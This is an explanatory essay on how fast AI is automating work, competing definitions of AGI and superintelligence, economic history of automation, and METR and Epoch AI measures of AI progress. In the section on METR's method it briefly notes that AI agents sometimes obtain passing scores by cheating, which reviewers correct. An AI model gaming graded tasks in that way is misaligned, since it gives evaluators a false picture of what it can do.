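# The Pace of AI Automation and the Case for AI That Far Exceeds Human Ability

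## What do automation, general AI and superintelligence mean?

Automation happens when a machine or a computer program takes over a task that people used to do. Power looms took over weaving in the nineteenth century, and spreadsheets took over adding up columns of numbers in the twentieth. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does things which otherwise take human thought, has extended automation to writing, programming, mathematics and scientific research. Many researchers now argue that the process is speeding up, that it will in time cover every kind of work, and that AI will far exceed what people can do. Others accept only some of these claims. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people using the same words in different senses, especially "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

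### Tasks and jobs

A task is one unit of work within a job, such as drafting a contract. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. An imaginary paralegal works 40 hours a week: 12 sorting documents for a lawsuit, 10 drafting routine letters and contracts, 6 checking citations, 8 talking with clients and witnesses, and 4 filing papers and watching deadlines. The firm then buys a program that does the sorting, drafting and citation checks, which took 28 of the 40 hours, or 70% of the week. The paralegal now spends perhaps 6 hours a week reviewing the program's work and still does the other tasks.

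So the program has automated 70% of the work, and the job still exists. What happens next depends on the firm and its customers. The firm might take on twice as many cases, give the paralegal some of the lawyers' work, or keep one paralegal where it used to employ two. An estimate that AI can do 70% of an occupation's tasks therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the people in it will lose their jobs, though newspapers often report it that way. Full automation is a much stronger condition. It means that machines can do every task, including physical ones, at or below the cost of a person.

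### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does only one kind of task, no matter how well it does it. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but cannot write a letter. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that how broad a system is and how good it is are separate: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, were general but barely articulate.

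Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. "Cognitive" leaves out tasks that need a body, so AGI could arrive without automating physical jobs such as plumbing. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The definition refers to skilled people because beating a person picked at random is a low bar when employers mostly hire specialists, as Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?*

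Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, whether through speed, numbers or better thinking, the three forms that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose definitions Todd lists, defines "much better" as a gap between the superintelligence and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares superintelligence with organisations instead. By its definition, a superintelligence would at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would take at most a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence to do the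 work for them.

### Where to draw the line for AGI

The simplest standard for general AI is matching skilled people at all cognitive tasks, the point at which an employer could replace anyone who works at a desk. This standard is strict because one persistent weakness disqualifies a system, and nobody can list all the tasks. Most people who use this kind of definition soften it a little. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton requires only "nearly all" the cognitive things that humans do. OpenAI's charter refers to work instead of cognitive tasks, and describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

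*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind position paper, objected to the economic definition because some tasks that require intelligence have no clear market value, and because a system may be able to do a job long before law and custom let anyone use it that way. It proposed instead a grid that classifies systems by performance, with five levels above ordinary software, and by generality, as either narrow or general.

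| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples (as of 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
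| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. To be rated at a given level of general AI, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and asking for help when needed. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the level that fits most older ideas of AGI. They did not specify the tasks or the exact share that a system must pass, but said the share would probably be very high and below 100%.

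A grid with only two columns has no place for systems that fall between them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the columns with five grades of generality. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, these grades depend on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. That seems right, because a program that can do half of all office work is very different from both a chess engine and a replacement for the whole office.

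A third approach defines AGI using the mental abilities that psychologists test in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories.

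The total score can mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia that severely limits its use, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. The total also depends on the choice to weight all the abilities equally. Because the tests cover core abilities and leave out specialist know-how, full marks would not show that a system could practise law. Google DeepMind's later framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten faculties, including attention and social cognition, but it reports where a system falls among a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. This sample is a less demanding standard than the skilled adults in Google DeepMind's 2023 grid.

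### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither specified a definition or a test.

If generality alone is enough, they were right, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig had already made the case in 2023. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". The consultancy Forrester also said AGI had arrived, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, but its definition requires only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. The answer changes under OpenAI's charter definition, because Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive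 Yesterday?*, found a major advance but no public evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Astra's place on the grid is debatable. The grid requires the ability to learn new skills, and Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once frontier models understand how an environment works, they generally need about as many actions as people do. That supports a "Competent" rating, but one test of learning can't establish that Astra is competent at most cognitive tasks.

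On the ability profile, whether Astra counts as general AI depends on memory. A model can carry its reasoning through a single test without being able to remember last month's work, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long prompts and searchable notes as workarounds that hide the missing ability. A model with full marks everywhere else would score only 90. Under the strict definition, Astra falls short if skilled people do even one task better. Creative work may be such a task, since Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra works faster but still lacks a creative spark.

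### How training produces uneven abilities

These verdicts disagree partly because AI is much better at some things than others, which results from how developers make it. A language model is a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word (or fragment of a word). The training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not encountered, so lower is better. Predicting well takes more than grammar. For example, a model that has learned some chemistry can better predict how a chemistry lesson continues.

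Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Developers often measure it in arithmetic operations. Using more compute to run a model lets the model work through a problem for longer, or lets many copies work at once.

Pretraining alone produces a model that imitates text well. Reinforcement learning then has the model practice tasks. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The grader can be a person or another model, but the method works best on verifiable tasks, such as writing proofs or code with tests, where a program can check the result quickly. This practice has made models much better at long chains of reasoning and at using tools, and has increased their time horizon, the length of task they can be expected to finish.

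Researchers call the resulting pattern of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, 2026) attributes it to gaps in the training data, which leave out brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. A published proof, for example, seldom records the hunches that led to it. Reinforcement learning probably adds to the unevenness, since mathematical work is easy to grade exactly and the running of a school is not. Likewise, in the paralegal's week, sorting documents leaves a written record and an answer that someone can check, while calming a nervous witness leaves little of either.

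AI will therefore reach human level at different times on different tasks. By the time a system matches people at its weakest tasks, it will have long surpassed them at its strongest. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

### Four claims that can come apart

The case that AI will take over human work and then leave human ability far behind is often put as a single story. It contains four claims:

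1. Automation is accelerating.
2. Automation will reach every kind of work.
3. AI's ability will not stop at the human level.
4. The change will be large, and perhaps fast.

Existing records can show whether automation is accelerating. The other claims are about the future, and evidence of acceleration is not enough to establish them. Machines could take over office tasks faster every year and then make no further progress on manual work, or on work that requires a licence or a client's trust. Automation could also proceed at a slow, steady pace and eventually extend to all work.

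Full automation doesn't require superintelligence either. An employer only needs a machine that does the task acceptably for less money. Superintelligence could also exist for years without full automation while factories built the robots, or for longer if people kept paying for human nurses and priests. The two are linked because AI that beats the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks can, by definition, do virtually all cognitive work. But it might not be able to do physical work, and it might cost more than human workers.

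AI could bring large changes without reaching AGI. Genewein and colleagues work through a case in which AI gains no new abilities and only gets cheaper. If the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year, which they consider conservative, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Automation would then spread widely. Todd notes that AI could also transform society if it were superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs.

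Someone can also believe that AI will become very capable and still expect modest effects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology", which, in Genewein and colleagues' summary, would mean effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, arriving slowly enough for societies to adapt. The most dramatic forecasts depend on something close to full automation, because economic growth of 30% a year is hard to reach while any essential task still requires a person. The fastest of these forecasts also depend on AI that speeds up AI research.

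## How fast did earlier automation go, and why did jobs survive it?

During the nineteenth century, power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. Bessen (2015) argues in *Toil and Technology* that using less labour per yard made cloth cheaper, and that people bought so much more of it that mills needed more weavers. Other occupations shrank almost to nothing. Still, after two centuries of mechanisation, most working-age adults in rich countries have jobs, and economists have a fairly simple model of why.

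### The task model

In the model, an economy is a long list of tasks. Joseph Zeira set out an early version in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). People do every task at first. Inventors then develop machines for some tasks, and a firm buys a machine only if it costs less than paying people to do the same task. An invention therefore automates nothing until wages are high enough or the machine is cheap enough, which is one reason rich countries use machines that poor countries don't.

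In the simplest version, firms spend the same share of their budget on every task. If machines do a fraction *α* of the tasks, their owners receive that fraction of national income and workers receive the rest, so the average hourly wage is

wage = (1 − *α*) × output per hour worked.

Automation raises *α*, which pushes wages down. It also raises output per hour, which pushes them up.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended the model and named three effects on the demand for workers. The displacement effect is the direct loss, because employers need fewer people for the same output once machines take over some tasks. The productivity effect raises demand for the tasks that people still do, because cheaper production lowers prices and customers buy more of the product or spend the savings on something else. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that suit people better than machines,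 as web design did when the internet arrived.

### One program, two outcomes

Suppose 100 paralegals in a city prepare 1,000 cases a week. Each case takes four hours at $25 an hour, so clients pay $100. A program then takes over half the tasks, saving two hours a case, and costs $10 a case to run. Preparing a case now costs $60, and competition between firms lowers the price to match. Since each case needs half as much labour, all the paralegals keep their jobs only if clients bring at least twice as many cases.

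| | Before | After, with strong demand response | After, with weak demand response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per case | $100 | $60 | $60 |
| Cases per week | 1,000 | 2,778 | 1,291 |
| Paralegal hours per case | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Paralegals employed | 100 | 139 | 65 |

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The table assumes an elasticity of 2 in the strong case and 0.5 in the weak one. Employment stays the same at the break-even elasticity, which is about 1.36. If the program were free, the price would fall to $50 and the break-even elasticity would be exactly 1. A more expensive program is therefore worse for the paralegals, because it removes just as many hours but attracts fewer new clients.

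The calculation also depends on the paralegals still having work to do. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, Bessen points out that employment in a job can increase when most of the job is automated, but must fall when all of it is.

### Farms, telephone exchanges and bank branches

In farming, demand grew too little to preserve jobs. The share of American workers in agriculture fell from about 41% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, while the population grew from 76 million to 281 million. Tractors, harvesters, fertiliser and better seed made food much cheaper to produce, but people don't eat several times as much when food gets cheaper. They spent the savings on other things, and the children of farm workers found jobs producing and selling them. Horses and mules had no new jobs to move into, and their number on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about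 3 million in 1960.

Telephone operators lost their work much more suddenly. In 1920 they made up about 2% of the female workforce in the United States, and they connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used census records to compare towns and smaller cities that had switched to dial service with similar places that had not. The switch took a few minutes, and afterwards the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators in a city fell by 50% to 80%.

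The change hurt the women who already had these jobs. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than comparable women elsewhere. Operators of all ages who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. But young women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to find work as those before them. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as new work. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

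Bank teller is the best-known example of a job that survived automation. American banks first installed cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. According to Bessen, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because this made branches cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. These changes nearly cancel out (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93), and the national number of teller jobs did not fall. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling loans and looking after small businesses.

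The number of bank tellers did eventually fall. There were 560,000 in 2010, and government forecasters expected 1% growth by 2020, according to an archived edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook entry *Tellers*. The 2026 edition puts the number at 339,200 in 2025, a fall of 39%, and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. Bank branches peaked in 2010 at more than 90,000, and about 20,000 have closed since, according to the Richmond Fed (2025), part of the US central bank. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but online banking and cheque deposits by phone gave customers less reason to visit one. These later technologies mattered most, and a study of cash machines alone would have missed them.

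The pace was similar in two of these cases. Agriculture's share of the workforce fell by an average of about 3% a year over the century, and teller jobs fell by 3.3% a year after 2010. If people work for about 40 years, retirement alone removes roughly 2.5% of an occupation's workers each year, so employers can make most of such a cut by not replacing people who leave. Even now, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 26,800 teller openings a year, all to replace workers who leave. When a city switched to dial, operator jobs there fell too quickly for departures to absorb the losses.

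### How much new work appeared, and when

New tasks have been very important over the long run. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60% of American workers in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles introduced after 1940.

The timing is less certain because two sources show opposite trends. In the same data, titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, while titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000. This suggests that many of the jobs computers made possible were slow to appear, since 2000 was 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers. The economist Jeffrey Lin, using different job catalogues, found that the share of new work fell from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000.

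Nothing guarantees that new work will keep up with the work machines take over. Industrial robots had already reduced employment and wages in the US before ChatGPT. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more robot per thousand workers in a US local labour market lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) attributes slower employment growth across the economy over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

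### Why powerful technologies spread slowly

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or computing, is one that many industries can use and that keeps improving. These technologies have changed the economy more than any others, usually over decades.

Factory electrification is the standard example, largely because of the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not reach half until around 1920. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine, so managers had to put machines where the shaft could reach them. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts,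 so they gained little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. This required new buildings and managers who knew how to use them, and few owners would tear down a working factory to make the change sooner.

The telephone company AT&T had the same difficulty with a much narrower technology. Inventors had produced mechanical switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s. Dial service reached 32% of its telephones by 1930, 60% by 1940 and all of them by 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that adoption was slow partly because nearly everything else the company did had developed around its operators, who were once more than half of its workforce.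 Preparing one exchange took two or three years, since the company had to get approval from regulators, give customers new telephones, and renumber and reprint the directory. The equipment also paid for itself only in larger markets at first. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but the similar town of Lowell, ten miles away, didn't get it until 1939.

Reorganisation of this kind also distorts productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Imagine a firm that assigns 10 of its 100 employees to redesigning its work around a new technology. Official statistics count their hours as an input but mostly don't count the redesign as an output, so the firm appears to become less productive. A few years later it produces more with the same staff, and its measured productivity jumps, partly because nobody recorded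 the earlier investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US data for the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software, and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology just because productivity statistics have not yet improved. But a useless technology would produce the same early dip, so the J-curve can also be used to excuse one that doesn't work. A useful technology can be distinguished from a useless one by checking whether firms are making the necessary investments, such as retraining staff and redesigning work, and whether the firms that have finished are getting better results.

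### The automation alarm of the 1960s

Slow diffusion helps explain why an earlier generation expected mass unemployment too soon. US unemployment reached 7.1% in 1961, as firms were installing their first computers and automatic machine tools. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy said the decade's major domestic challenge was to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers. Two years later a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost unlimited output with little human help, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an income.

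A national commission on automation, set up by Congress, concluded in 1966 that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general. It blamed the high unemployment mainly on weak demand. Unemployment fell to 3.8% in 1966 and 3.5% in 1969, after a large tax cut in 1964 and rising spending on the Vietnam War increased demand. Automation continued during those years, which supports the commission's conclusion. The commission still took the harm to individual workers seriously, and recommended a minimum income and public jobs for people who could not find other work.

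The alarm was wrong about the 1960s because machines could do little then. A computer in 1964 could run a payroll, but it couldn't read a handwritten letter or hold a conversation. The memorandum's reasoning about machines that need little human help was therefore never tested.

### Rising wages with a falling labour share

Workers care about pay as well as keeping their jobs. Many people judge how well workers are doing by the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, which fell in the United States from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show why pay can rise while the labour share falls. The average hourly wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. Suppose an economy produces $50 per hour of work and pays workers 60% of it, so the average wage is $30. If automation cuts the share to 55% but raises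 output to $60, the wage rises to $33. If output rises only to $52, the wage falls to $28.60. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for cases like the second, where automation displaces workers but adds little to productivity.

This has a limit, because workers who receive none of the output earn nothing, however large it is. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work. They estimate that the actual share was above that level in all 12 industrialised countries they examined, so further automation would have raised average wages. For the United States, they attribute about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. Most of the rest came from better technology and more capital per worker. In the other 11 countries,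 the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

The direction of the argument is more convincing than the exact figure of 16%. The estimate comes from fitting a formula to national data, and its size depends on the units used to measure capital. It also assumes competitive markets. If the labour share fell because powerful firms raised prices or held down pay, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall with it. A higher average wage can also hide losses for many workers, and capital's growing share of income mainly benefits its owners.

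### The condition behind the record

In each of these cases, people could still do some tasks better or more cheaply than machines. Farm workers' children could work on assembly lines, young women who might have been operators could type letters, and tellers could win over small-business owners. Horses, by contrast, could do little besides pull and carry, and engines did both more cheaply. Bessen relied on the same condition when he argued in 2015 that mass unemployment was not imminent. His examples of what people still did better were a financial adviser's reassurance when markets fall and a good doctor's bedside manner, and he wrote that computer scientists did not expect computers to acquire such abilities anytime soon.

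## Is AI improving faster than it used to?

Earlier automation left work for people because machines could not do all of it, so much now depends on how quickly AI is gaining abilities. If the length of task that AI can finish starts at one hour and doubles every year, it grows by one hour in the first year and by 16 hours in the fifth, but the growth rate stays the same. Progress accelerates in a stronger sense if the doubling time gets shorter. On most measures with a long enough record, progress did speed up around 2024. Those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, though, and AI does much less well on work that is hard to grade.

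### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to define a model's 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

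For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.

Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. Reviewers look for passing scores that the agent got by cheating and correct them.

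Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. If a model has a horizon of two hours and *β* is 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The model's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

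A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could split them up.

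The task times are for a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with complete instructions and a result a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of using a program's score. An eight-hour horizon would therefore not mean AI could do everyone's daily job.

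### A shorter doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models released between 2019 and early 2025 doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found much faster growth for recent models. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the journalist Hamza Faisal gives the update's doubling time as about 3.6 months. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

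A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, which gives the last column below.

| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| First paper, March 2025, models since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Version 1.1, January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
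| Update, November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Growth has clearly been faster since 2023 than a single trend from 2019 would suggest. It is less clear whether growth is still speeding up. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. The two estimates come from different tasks and models, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown, but the November update shows no sign of a second acceleration.

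The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the estimated growth between them was faster.

Another weakness is the data on how long tasks take humans. METR had measured these times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the calculation with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a working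 week into about two days or more than two weeks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger experts to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a problem that affects the trend more directly. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In version 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Part of the rapid growth between them probably came from crossing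 this easier range. That can't explain the later growth from about an hour to about a week.

A forecast gives a separate check. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the prediction much too conservative, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6. A horizon of a working week by November is near the top of Cotra's range. But the individual estimates are very rough. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the suite were still hard enough to separate the best models. METR added longer tasks in November, which helps, but most of the times humans need for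 them are again estimates.

### Four measures and eight curves

Time horizons are only one measure, and a person looking at a chart can easily see a bend that isn't there. The research group Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale
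- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

Taking the logarithm of the time horizon turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. For that measure, acceleration means growth faster than exponential.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and a separate line for earlier models. A third allowed at most one bend. The other five got steeper continuously, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reached infinity at a finite date.

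A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to data from the early AI models, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

On three of the four measures, the single straight line was not the best fit. The separate lines fit best across those three, with a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared in 2024 and progress about two to three times as fast afterwards. Several of the continuously steepening curves also fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not identify a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters a great deal for forecasts, because two straight lines imply that progress sped up once, while a hyperbola implies that it keeps speeding up. As of April 2026, the data could not firmly distinguish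 between them.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers have tried hardest to improve models. Epoch AI warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. The acceleration is therefore well supported only for tasks with checkable answers.

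### The latest index scores

ECI scores have continued to rise since the study. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, put the new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, up from 166. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5.2's five-point gain over GPT-6 Astra would have taken about four months, but it came two months after Astra's release. A single release is not enough to establish another acceleration.

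Different companies may have gone through the same kind of acceleration at different times. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), separated the ECI scores by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. If each company sped up once, the leading edge is now moving at about twice its old pace, not four times. Nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), reports that METR estimates Anthropic's recent progress at about twice the historical rate and sees a larger role for AI itself in that progress. The ECI scores alone can't show which explanation is right, since either would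 produce a steeper line.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

Benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. Pretraining loss stays useful for longer, because no model predicts unseen text perfectly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

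The record gives log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%. Standard scaling laws, which are formulas for how log-perplexity falls as developers add compute and data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

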